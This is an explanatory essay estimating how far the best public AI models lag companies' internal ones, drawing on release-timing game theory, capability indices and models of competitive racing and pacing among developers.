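# Simulating the Competition Among AI Developers, and Estimating How Far Public Models Lag the Best Internal Ones

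## What is being estimated, and why competition matters to it

The release lag is how long the best AI model available to the public trails the best model that exists anywhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies train large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, code and work through long tasks. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release, while staff tested and refined them.

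Outsiders learn little about a model during those months, and even invited examiners can pass on only part of what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, a high level of access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anyone else who wants to know how far ahead the unreleased models are has to estimate it.

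### Whose model, and who can use it

A public model is one that any paying customer or member of the public can use. A restricted model is open only to outside organisations that the developer selects. An internal model is open only to the developer's staff and any examiners it invites.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview went from internal to restricted in the spring of 2026. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, dates staff access to 24 February and the launch under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations, to 7 April. The public got a close relative, Fable 5, on 9 June. Its measured ability is almost the same, and scaling01 thinks it is probably a smaller model that Anthropic trained to imitate Mythos Preview. So the wait was six weeks if the restricted launch counts as a release, and fifteen if only a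 public one does. (Staff may have had an earlier version in February, which would shorten both.)

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release policy, makes a similar division. In its game, a lab can release a new model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some number of rounds before adversaries get it, or withhold it from both. Each round of withholding lowers the lab's payoff. Only the second option gives defenders a period with a better model than their adversaries have, which is the usual argument for restricted access.

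The lag also depends on whose best model public models are measured against. The research frontier is the most capable model that exists anywhere on a given date, released or not, and the company that holds it may not have the best public model. Suppose company A holds the frontier with an internal model that scores 170 on some scale of ability, and sells a model that scores 162. Company B sells one that scores 166. A's public model is 8 points behind its internal one, but customers can buy from B, so the public is only 4 points behind the frontier. In points, the public's lag can never exceed the gap between the frontier company's internal and public models, because anyone can buy that company's public model.

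### Months and points

Release lag is the number of months since the research frontier was at the level of today's best public model. Capability gap is the difference in measured ability between two models on the same date, in points on a capability index. Such an index gives each model a single score, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In the best-known index, from the research group Epoch AI, every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope (how sharply scores on it rise with ability), and a model's score is the ability that best predicts its results across all the benchmarks it was tested on.

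A gap in points is easier to interpret alongside the same gap in months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and equals 2 points a month.

The number of index points that a given lag represents differs between companies and changes over time. In July 2026 scaling01 fitted a trend of 25 points a year to Anthropic's models and 14.3 to OpenAI's, so a three-month lag equaled about 6 points at Anthropic and under 4 at OpenAI. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 as a year earlier, according to the METR finding covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If index scores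 rise in step with that pace, a three-month lag now equals twice as many points as it did a year earlier. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap in ability to widen for this reason even if the gap in time does not.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* calculates such a gap from a chart in METR's assessment. On a daily average from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model led its best public one by about 5 points on Anthropic's own version of the index. This figure covers only one company, and it is an upper bound on the industry's gap only if Anthropic held the research frontier throughout. Another company may have had a better model that nobody has charted.

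### Looking back and looking forward

"How far behind is this model?" can be a backward-looking question about when the frontier was at this model's current level, or a forward-looking question about when this model's developer will reach today's frontier.

Take companies A and B again. A's internal model, the frontier, scores 170 today and has been gaining 2 points a month. B's public model scores 166, B has nothing better in-house, and B gains 1 point a month. The frontier passed 166 two months ago, so looking back, B's model is two months behind. B will need four months to reach 170, so looking forward, B is four months behind. The two answers agree only when the follower's scores repeat the leader's after a constant delay.

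scaling01 ran both calculations for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. American models had reached its level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. Looking forward, the trend for Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, which scaling01 reports as a gap of 11 months. Part of the difference is bookkeeping, because those 11 months start from Mythos Preview's launch in April. Counted from Kimi K3's own announcement, the wait is a little under eight.

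Release lag is a backward-looking measure, as are the lags in *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of open-weight and closed models across 17 benchmarks. Such lags can be calculated from past records alone, whereas a forward-looking measure requires a forecast of a developer's progress. The forward-looking question also changes when the developer of the best public model holds the frontier. That company has already reached today's frontier, so the question becomes when it will release what it has.

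### The two parts of the lag

A public model is already some months old when the company releases it. The preparation delay, *d*, is the time from when a model first works inside the company to its public release. After release, the model stays the same while internal work continues, so the lag grows by a month each month until the next release.

If a company releases every *m* months, and each release is the best model it had *d* months before, then *t* months after a release the lag is *d* + *t*. It runs from *d*, just after a release, to *d* + *m*, just before the next one. Since *t* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *m*, the average lag is

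*d* + *m*/2.

With a preparation delay of two months and a release every two months, the lag runs from 2 to 4 months and averages 3.

The value for *m* is realistic, since the leading developers in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a study of how fast AI models lose their commercial value, release about six times a year. The value for *d* is harder to check from outside because companies seldom announce the day a model first worked. It also matters more, because adding a month to *d* increases the average lag by a month, twice as much as adding a month to *m*.

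The formula assumes that the frontier rises a little every day, but internal models also arrive in steps. If a company has just released its best model and has nothing newer, its customers have no lag, however old the model is. The formula also describes only one company. If several frontier companies staggered their releases, the best public model would improve more often than any one of them releases, and the *m*/2 part would shrink. In practice, their releases bunch together. In the same study, Anthropic's median frontier release came one week after a rival's, so the public tends to get several new models at about the same time and then wait.

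### The argument from competition

Outsiders can see *m* in the release dates. The case for a short *d*, and for expecting *m* to stay short, rests largely on competition:

1. Several companies have models of similar ability, and many customers will move to a better one when it appears.
2. A company that holds back a finished model therefore loses revenue and standing to any rival that releases first.
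3. To avoid that loss, each company releases a new model soon after it works, which keeps *d* short.
4. Because rivals keep improving, each company also has to release often, which keeps *m* short.
5. The company that holds the research frontier is under the same pressure as the others.
6. So the best public model is never more than *d* + *m*, a few months, behind the research frontier.

In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders write that AI companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and evaluation, and that they think mounting competition is the main cause. OpenAI's history fits this explanation. When it had a large lead, it finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret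 for about ten months. Buck and Anders doubt that it could now hold back a leading model for seven months. However, two old cases from one company are weak evidence for a general rule. Long delays also did not always mean that internal models were far ahead of public ones. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead" of the public ones, in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*.

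Premise 5 is the weakest. Buck and Anders themselves expect the pressure to ease if one company pulls clearly ahead, for instance because its models speed up its own research. An unreleased model can also be worth more as a tool than as a product. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as writing in September 2026 that the company's Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available".

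### The reply that the race is too complex

One reply is that competition matters but nothing reliable follows from it. The best time for a company to release a model depends on what it thinks its rivals have, which they keep secret, and on chip supply, regulators, safety test results and what investors want to hear. A simulation needs an assumption about each of these, and a small change to one assumption might change the decision from releasing now to waiting. On this view, the results mostly reflect the guesses that went into the simulation.

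Sceptics can already find support in very small models of the race. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* includes a release game, a mathematical model in which two identical rival developers decide each month whether to release or wait. When a release costs between 1 and 3 percent of annual revenue, the best responses cycle. Whatever plan one developer adopts, the other's best response gives the first a reason to change, so the pair never settle. The game settles again at 4 percent and above. If a model of two identical firms can fail to give a stable prediction, a model of five or six different firms that keep secrets from each other is unlikely to do better.

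But the argument from competition may not depend on a prediction of that kind. It concludes that the lag has an upper limit, which can hold however the race unfolds. Suppose that some developer is never more than *x* months behind the research frontier, needs at most *d* months to prepare a model, and never goes more than *m* months between releases. Then the public is never more than *x* + *d* + *m* months behind, whoever leads and even if the leader releases nothing. If *x* is 3 and *d* and *m* are each 2, the limit is seven months.

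To reject a bound, a sceptic has to give a reason to think that one of the three numbers is large. The difficulty of predicting release dates is not such a reason. Release dates give *m*, and company disclosures sometimes give *d*, but *x* is the most open to doubt because a company that had secretly pulled far ahead would look much like its rivals from outside. Claims from insiders therefore carry weight. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports insiders' claims that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

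### Why the size of the lag matters

Forecasters usually extend trends in public models. If the lag is three months, an ability that such a trend predicts for June will already exist inside some company in March, and companies use their internal models to help build the next ones. Delays of this size change forecasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, simulated a rule that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. When the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

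Safety researchers outside the companies mostly study public models, so the lag determines how out of date the models they study are. Buck and Anders estimate that an insider's information gives about 2.5 months of foresight, a gap they call tolerable at present. They worry that if progress becomes much faster, being two months behind could make much of an outsider's research irrelevant.

Lifland simulated a policy proposal from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which the chief executive of Anthropic outlines legislation. Patel wants a stricter version, in which a model must have been in public use for at least 90 days before it may help build its successor. How much stricter this is depends on *d*. A company that needs two months to prepare a release would have to wait about five months from the day the model worked, compared with two or three under Amodei's rule, and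 it could shorten the wait only by releasing sooner.

The lag also matters for security. As AI Frontiers pointed out, someone who steals an internal model gets a head start as long as the lag itself over someone who waits for the release. The lag can also give security firms time to use the new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

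## Building a model of when developers release

The argument from competition rests on a trade-off between the money a release costs and the customers a developer loses to rivals by waiting. A release game quantifies both and calculates how often firms would release if each did what was best for itself. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, by Zhang, Zhang and Xu, contains one that is simple enough to follow in full. They calibrated the December 2026 version to sales data from 2024 to 2026.

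### The rules

Two identical firms each have one model on the market. Every month, they simultaneously choose whether to release a new model or wait. A firm that releases pays a fixed cost, *F*, and replaces its model with one at the research frontier. Waiting costs nothing, but the firm keeps selling its current model while the frontier advances.

The position at any time is how many months each firm's model is behind the frontier. Suppose firm 1's model is 2 months behind and firm 2's is 5. If firm 1 waits and firm 2 releases, the gaps next month are 3 for firm 1 and 0 for firm 2. Each gap can run from 0 to 36, so there are 1,369 possible positions.

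A strategy is a rule that gives a firm's choice in every position. In this game the choice depends only on the two current gaps and is never random, so economists would call the rule a pure Markov strategy. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing only its own.

### Market shares and profit

Customers choose between firm 1's model, firm 2's model and an open-weight alternative that improves in step with the frontier. Their choices follow a logit formula, which economists often use for markets with several competing products. Firm 1's share of the market is

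*s*₁ = exp(θ*k*₁) / [*A* + exp(θ*k*₁) + exp(θ*k*₂)],

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the capabilities of the two models relative to the frontier, θ is how strongly customers respond to capability, and *A* is the appeal of the open-weight alternative. The unit of capability is one standard deviation across the models on sale, a measure of how widely they differ.

Most of the values come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies.

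| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capability coefficient, θ | 2.74 per standard deviation | Fitted to weekly sales, February 2024 to May 2026 |
| Growth of the frontier | 1.06 standard deviations a year | Close to the measured 1.03 |
| Profit margin | 60% of revenue | Middle of a plausible range of 40 to 80% |
| Discount factor | 0.9 a year | Assumption |
| Share of the open-weight alternative | 19% when both firms are a month behind | Sales data, last quarter of the sample |

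At these values, the frontier gains about 0.09 standard deviations a month, and a model's weight in the formula, exp(θ*k*), falls by 21.5 percent with each month it is behind the frontier. If both firms have just released, each has 42 percent of the market and the open-weight alternative has 16 percent. If firm 1 is at the frontier and firm 2 is six months behind, firm 1 has 62 percent and firm 2 has 15 percent. If both are six months behind, each has 28 percent and the alternative has 44 percent.

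A firm's monthly profit is its market share, times the margin, times a twelfth of annual market revenue. If its rival is at the frontier, a firm earns 0.29 percent of annual market revenue more each month by selling a new model than by selling one that is a month behind. The monthly gain is 0.8 percent if the old model is three months behind, so a release that costs 0.6 percent of annual market revenue pays for itself within a month.

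The coefficient of 2.74 probably overstates how strongly most customers react. OpenRouter's buyers can switch models by changing one line of code, which makes them the most sensitive part of the market. The game also lets customers switch at once, whereas in the sales data half of the adjustment to a new model takes five and a half weeks. A company whose customers are slower to leave gains less from each release and would probably release less often than the firms in the game.

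### Why the firms take turns

Profit rises with capability at an increasing rate as long as the firm has less than half of the market. Economists call such a relationship convex. The slope of the market share with respect to capability is θ*s*(1 − *s*), and the rate at which that slope changes is

θ²*s*(1 − *s*)(1 − 2*s*),

which is positive whenever *s* is below one half. A small improvement to a model that few people use wins few customers, because most of them still clearly prefer something else. The same improvement wins more when the model is already close to being many customers' first choice.

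Zhang, Zhang and Xu illustrate this with a market like the one in their data, where each of three leading developers has 27 percent. A developer that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead of the others, a little over three months of frontier progress, raises its share to 46 percent, while one that falls 0.3 behind drops to 14 percent. The gain of 19 points is larger than the loss of 13, so a developer that spent half its time ahead and half behind would average 30 percent, more than the 27 percent it gets by keeping pace. With only two firms, each has about 40 percent of the market when both are a month behind, and the curvature that produces this effect is about half as strong.

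Convexity rules out a smooth race in which both firms improve their public models a little every day. When Zhang, Zhang and Xu tried to solve a model of such a race, each firm's best response to a rival that kept pace was to jump ahead or fall back. A firm 0.3 standard deviations behind invested almost nothing.

The firms in the monthly game never release together, partly because a firm that releases just after a rival only draws level. If it waits a month or two, the rival's model has aged, and the same spending puts the firm ahead.

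How large a jump a firm waits for depends on what a release costs. Zhang, Zhang and Xu show this with a simpler calculation, in which the rival's model stays at a fixed level and the firm considers only its next release. Let Δ be how much better the new model is than the public one, and *G*(Δ) the extra profit per year from releasing it. With progress at speed *g* and an interest rate *r*, the firm should release when

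*gG*′(Δ)/*r* = *G*(Δ) − *rF*.

The left side is how fast the release's value grows if the firm waits for the model to improve further. The right side is the interest the firm loses by delaying that value. For small improvements, *G* rises more and more steeply, so the firm gains by waiting. Once the new model would win most of the available customers, *G* flattens out and the firm should release. A higher *F* raises the improvement at which the firm should release, which lengthens the time between releases.

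### Solving the game

Zhang, Zhang and Xu solved the two-firm game by computer. They started from some strategy for firm 2 and worked out firm 1's best reply. The value of a position to firm 1 is this month's profit, less *F* if it releases, plus 0.991 times the value of the position that follows. (A factor of 0.991 a month compounds to 0.9 a year.) In each position, firm 1 makes the choice with the higher value. Because the value of each position depends on the values of others, the computer starts with guesses and recalculates them until they stop changing, a method called value iteration.

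Next they held firm 1's new strategy fixed, found firm 2's best reply, and kept alternating until neither strategy changed. At that point each strategy is a best reply to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. Finally they simulated the two firms playing it and discarded the first 20 years so that the starting position would not affect the results. The procedure stops at the first equilibrium it reaches, and the game may have others with different timing.

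### Results at different release costs

The cost of a release, as a percentage of the market's annual revenue, largely determines how often the firms release.

| Release cost | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1–3% | 4% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per firm a year | 6 | 4 | 4 | no equilibrium | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Changes of lead a year | 12 | 8 | 8 | – | 3 | 2.4 |
| Median months from the rival's release to a firm's own | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 6 | 5 |
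| Releases per firm if both maximised joint profit | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.5–2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Releases per firm that would be best for firms and customers together | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

In the range of 1 to 3 percent, the best replies cycle. Outside that range, the firms take turns releasing, and each release takes the lead from the other firm.

Which column fits the real industry depends on what counts as a cost of releasing. Zhang, Zhang and Xu put the plausible range at a few tenths of a percent to a few percent, because a frontier training run costs roughly $100 million to $1 billion. That is 0.4 to 4 percent of annual revenue in a $25 billion market. But a developer that would train the model anyway, for its own research, has already spent that money when it decides whether to release. Its remaining costs are evaluation, safety work and setting up the service, which points to the low-cost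 columns. The leading developers' actual rate of four to six releases a year also points to those columns.

In the game, two identical firms swap the lead several times a year, which fits the industry less well. Anthropic had the largest weekly revenue in 106 of the 116 weeks in the sales data. Its median frontier release came a week after a rival's, while the game predicts a gap of one or two months at low cost. Real developers differ in ways the game leaves out, and those differences seem to affect who leads more than how often anyone releases.

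The fourth row of the table allows a rough test of how much rivalry contributes. If the two firms acted as a cartel and maximised their joint profit, each would still release four times a year at the lowest cost, compared with six when they compete. At a cost of 6 percent, competition raises the rate only from 1.1 to 1.2 releases a year. Most of the pressure to release therefore comes from other sources, particularly the open-weight alternative, which would also take customers from a cartel. The cost of a release also matters far more than rivalry, since raising it from 0.4 to 6 percent cuts the number of releases by four fifths.

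### The lag in the game

Zhang, Zhang and Xu do not calculate how far the best public model lags the frontier, but we can infer it from the release pattern. Every release is at the frontier, so the best public model is always the newest one, and its lag is the time since it came out. The longest lag is the longest wait between one firm's release and the other's.

At a cost of 0.4 percent, each firm releases every two months, and never in the same month as its rival, so a new model arrives every month. At 0.6 or 0.8 percent, each firm releases every three months, so the waits between one firm's release and the other's must alternate between one month and two. At 4 percent, each firm releases every eight months, and the reported median of six months suggests that the waits alternate between six months and two. At 6 percent, each firm releases every ten months, with waits of five months.

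If the two waits are *a* and *b* months, the average lag is

(*a*² + *b*²) / 2(*a* + *b*),

because the lag averages *a*/2 during the first wait and *b*/2 during the second, and the longer wait takes up more of the time. The lags below are calculations from the published release pattern and do not appear in the paper.

| Release cost | Waits between releases (months) | Longest lag (months) | Average lag (months) |
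|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6–0.8% | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 4% | 2 and 6 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 6% | 5 and 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

When the waits are equal, the average lag is *m*/4, where *m* is the number of months between one firm's releases. This is half the average for a single company, *m*/2. If the two firms released at the same time, as the leading developers nearly do, the average would return to *m*/2, which is 1 to 1.5 months at low cost and 4 to 5 months at high cost. The longest lags would be 2 to 3 months at low cost and 8 to 10 months at high cost.

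### No preparation delay and no secret lead

All of these lags are too short because, in the game, a firm can sell a frontier model as soon as it decides to release, with no time spent on preparation. If preparation takes both firms the same time and does not change how often they release, the lag grows by that amount. With two months of preparation, the lag would range from two months to three or four at low cost, and from two months to seven or eight at high cost.

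Other models of the race include a delay. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others and begin to earn profits only after a deployment lag, so each firm has to react to where its rival was some time ago. Firms in the release game, however, always know exactly where they stand relative to each other, because they differ only in the age of their public models.

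That follows from the game's other strong assumption, a shared frontier. Both firms could release equally good models in any given month, so neither can be ahead in secret. If one firm's internal models were instead three months ahead of the other's, the public could be up to three months further behind the frontier than the table shows whenever the weaker firm had made the latest release. The stronger firm might also release a model just good enough to beat its rival and keep its best one for itself. The game rules this out because every release is the best model that exists.

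The game predicts only the *m* term of the upper limit *x* + *d* + *m*. It sets *x* (how far some developer is behind the frontier) and *d* (the preparation delay) to zero, so it is not evidence that either is small.

A restricted release would also lengthen the lag, because everyone who depends on public models stays one generation behind while the restriction lasts. *The Oracle's Gambit* allows restricted releases, but this game does not.

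### Models in which rivalry makes release too early

Competing firms release too seldom by the measure in the last row of the results table. The ideal rate in that measure is based on profits and the benefit to customers, but excludes harm from unsafe AI models. In several other models of competition that include such harm, competition makes companies release too early. Most of these are preemption games, in which each firm moves once and has an advantage if it goes first. Time is continuous in these games, so a firm that expects its rival to release on a certain day can always release a moment before.

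*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) describes two firms that start developing at the same time and whose models improve quickly at first, then more slowly. The first to release gets a fixed share of the market, more than half, and the other gets the rest. Very early on, releasing second is better because a much improved model makes up for the smaller share. The equilibrium release time is when releasing first becomes just as good.

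Qi works through an example in which the first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market and a model reaches 63 percent of its maximum quality after one unit of time. The equilibrium release comes at 0.38, when quality is about 32 percent of the maximum. A firm without a rival would wait until 2.40, and the best time for society is 2.64. Rivalry therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the gap between the equilibrium release time and the best time for society, and disregard for safety accounts for the rest.

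These figures depend heavily on the first-mover advantage. If the first firm gets 55 percent instead of 70, the same equation gives a release time of 1.05. There is also little evidence that an early release secures a lasting share of the market. A frontier model on OpenRouter loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks, so any lasting advantage must carry over to the developer's later models.

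Qi's treatment of safety is also open to question. Qi assumes that harm falls as quality rises, and that a perfectly developed model causes none. This fits defects that more testing would remove, but not misuse, where a more capable model can do more damage.

Qi also considers a rule that makes firms freeze a finished model and wait a set time before releasing it. Qi argues that firms would respond by finishing earlier, so the public would get a worse model on the same date. The payoffs in the proof do not support this, because the wait reduces the value of going first and of going second by the same factor, which cancels out. Firms would finish at the same time as without the rule and release later by the full length of the wait. If so, competition would not lead firms to offset a fixed preparation delay by finishing their models earlier.

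Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the cognitive work that people can. Here the first-mover advantage is nearly total. The chance that the system is safe, π, rises with the time spent on safety research, and a failure costs both players the same amount, *D*. If the system is worth *V*, deployment costs *I* and the second player gets a share *S* of the value, then

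- the first player expects (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- the second player expects *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The term with *D* is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect whether going first is better. A player goes first once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however bad the disaster would be. If π = 0.5, *I* = 1, *S* = 0 and *D* = 10, going first is better than going second once *V* exceeds 2, but deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds 12. When *V* is between 2 and 12, the players race to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

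The result depends on how Tan calculates the second player's payoff, which assumes that if a player waits, the rival deploys at that same moment with the same chance of disaster. If waiting led the rival to wait as well, the eventual deployment would be safer, and *D* would matter again. Tan's model also describes a single, final deployment, so it is a poor guide to ordinary releases, where a company that comes second can take the lead a few weeks later.

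Competition can also have the opposite effect. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses two periods instead of continuous time. A firm can launch its model in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to launch. If a firm launches alone and its model proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. An unsafe model does harm for one period before the firm withdraws it. The two firms' models may share flaws, since AI companies build their systems in similar ways.

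When private testing is accurate, launching early reveals nothing that a test would not. If an immediate launch has a negative expected payoff, the two firms would jointly do best to wait, but the first-mover advantage can lead both to launch. When testing is poor and the models share the same flaws, one firm's launch reveals whether the other's model is safe, so each has a reason to let the other go first. Choi and colleagues find cases in which the firms would jointly do best if both launched immediately, but only one or neither does, so rivalry keeps models inside companies for longer.

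## Is the competition too complex to simulate?

Game theorists who model the AI race disagree even about whether competition makes companies release AI systems too early or too late. A sceptic could say that anyone free to choose the assumptions can build a model that gives the answer they want.

Nobody seems to have published the argument that the competition is too complex for estimating the release lag, but several authors come close. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, write that game-theoretic models "become intractable" as their actors become more varied, know different things and affect each other in more ways. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, admit that their two-country model leaves out much real complexity, but defend it as a neutral way to compare strategies. Writers in *Lawfare*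 reject the idea of a race, arguing that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so fast that a company racing ahead often speeds up its competitors.

The full case against simulation has six parts. Developers' best responses may cycle, so that they never settle on a plan. The game may have several equilibria and no way to choose between them. Companies hide what they have. The companies are few and unequal. Governments change the rules. Nobody has measured some of the numbers that matter most. All six are true of the real industry to some degree, but some are much more serious obstacles to simulation than others.

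### Best responses that cycle

Suppose developer A does best by releasing in the same week as developer B, so that reviewers compare the two models, while B does best with a week to itself. If B plans to release in week 1, A chooses week 1 too. B then prefers week 2, A follows, and B moves back to week 1, so no pair of fixed plans is stable.

Theory suggests that such cycles are common in complicated games. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) starts from a very simple way of learning, in which each player gives the best reply to the opponent's last move. It finds that the share of a game made up of best-reply cycles, rather than stable points, explains more than three quarters of the variation in how often more realistic learning methods fail to settle. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that even with two players and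 two actions each, a cycle of best replies prevents settling if the players learn quickly enough.

Games become harder to predict as the number of moves and players grows. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) generated two-player games at random and found a wide range of conditions that led to "inherently unpredictable behavior". *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) found that the range of conditions in which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

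These results apply only partly to AI developers. In a randomly generated game, a small change of plan can have any effect on profit, but in a real market a newer model reliably sells better than an older one, which rules out most of the payoffs a random generator could produce. The market also has few players. In the sales data behind *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, only three developers held more than 5 percent of paid revenue throughout the last year.

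A cycle still limits what can happen. Researchers can compute some stable cycles, and *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes them as an interpretable case between equilibrium and chaos. In the example of the two developers, both always release in week 1 or week 2, though nobody can predict which. The release game has no equilibrium when a release costs 1 to 3 percent of annual revenue, so researchers cannot use it to predict release dates at those costs, but this does not imply that a firm might wait for years.

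### Several equilibria and a hidden lag

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, combines two of the sceptic's problems, several equilibria and hidden capabilities. In its model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disasters arrive. A hazard of 0.2 a year means an 18 percent chance of disaster within a year.

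A firm's profit at any moment is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

and it discounts future profits at a rate *r*. The game has two main patterns of play:

- **Racing:** both firms develop at full speed whatever happens.
- **Pacing:** both firms advance in step with the safety threshold, at speed *g*, and so run no risk. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader waits for it unless waiting would cost too much.

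Suppose first that each firm can see the other's progress, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), disaster is so unlikely that both firms do better racing together than pacing together, and only racing is an equilibrium. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a firm gains by slowing down even when its rival races, so only pacing is an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria.

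Fudenberg and Koh then add the deployment lag, *L*. Both firms take this long to prepare a new capability for release, and until then it is hidden and earns nothing. Because of this lag, if one firm secretly speeds up, its rival doesn't notice until *L* later, when the first firm is (1 − *g*)*L* ahead. The rival then races too, but never catches up.

According to Proposition 4 of the paper, pacing never survives this temptation below the lower cutoff, and survives it at any lag above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag *L* is at most a limit *L*\*, at which secretly speeding up is exactly as beneficial as pacing. Racing is a possible outcome at every lag.

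To see how sensitive the limit is, take α = 0.6, β = 0.4, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3. The cutoffs are then 0.10 and 0.30. Pacing forever is worth 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)] = 5 times a firm's initial rate of profit. A firm that speeds up secretly gets

*B*(*L*) = [1 − e^(−(λ − 0.1)*L*)]/(λ − 0.1) + e^(−(λ − 0.1)*L*)/(λ + 0.1),

where the first term is its profit before the rival notices and the second is its profit afterwards. Setting *B*(*L*) equal to 5 gives

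*L*\* = −ln[1 − 25(λ − 0.1)²]/(λ − 0.1).

| Hazard, λ | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 |
| 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 5.5 |
| 0.30 | no limit |

If the real lag is 2 units of time, firms can restrain themselves when the hazard of an industry-ending disaster is 0.20, but not when it is 0.15. Nobody knows the hazard nearly that precisely, so the sceptic is right that this game cannot forecast whether developers will slow down. Even where pacing is possible, racing is too, and the game cannot predict which will happen.

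The lag may matter less than it appears to from the table. If one unit of time is a year, a three-month lag is 0.25 units, and pacing is sustained at any hazard above about 0.11, compared with 0.10 when there is no lag. A lag of a few months therefore changes the prediction only in a narrow band of hazards.

A more basic limitation of using the game to estimate the release lag is that *L* is an input. The game can show how a lag of a given length affects restraint, but not what makes the lag longer or shorter.

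### A range that holds in every equilibrium

A game with several equilibria can still yield a useful conclusion. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse a simpler game in which two firms advance at a fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. The game can have several equilibria, but in all of them the frontier ends up between the same two levels. The lower is where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. The upper is where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed that its equally advanced rival was about to stop. At each level, the hazard equals the percentage gain in profit from going further.

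The two levels are close together in several of their examples but can be far apart. If the firms divide a market by a logit formula like the one in the release game, with no open-weight alternative, a firm's percentage gain from developing further equals its rival's market share. If a firm's weight in that formula is exp(*k*), where *k* is its technology level, and the hazard rises by 0.1 with each level, the lower level is 1.6 and the upper level is 5.

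The upper level also depends on each firm seeing immediately when its rival stops and trusting that the rival is rational. If firms find out too slowly, there is another equilibrium in which neither ever stops.

### What secrecy does to a model

The competition can be modeled even when companies keep secrets. *Information Hazards in AI Races* solves a race in which companies' capabilities are unknown, private or public. A company that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two labs each have private evidence of danger and decide whether to share it. Even strong warnings can fail to make the labs act together, partly because each may suspect the other of exaggerating the risk to slow a rival down.

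Each such model must assume what companies believe about one another, but outsiders have little evidence about those beliefs. A simulation of rivals that keep secrets from one another can show how a wrong belief would change their behaviour, but not which wrong beliefs OpenAI or Google holds today.

### Few players, new rules and unmeasured numbers

Having few developers makes the calculations easier. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model developers who each choose whether to open-source their models and who care about their lead over their best competitor. They prove that checking for an equilibrium in which at least one developer open-sources its models is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of developers grows. But with six developers and two choices each, a computer can check all 64 combinations.

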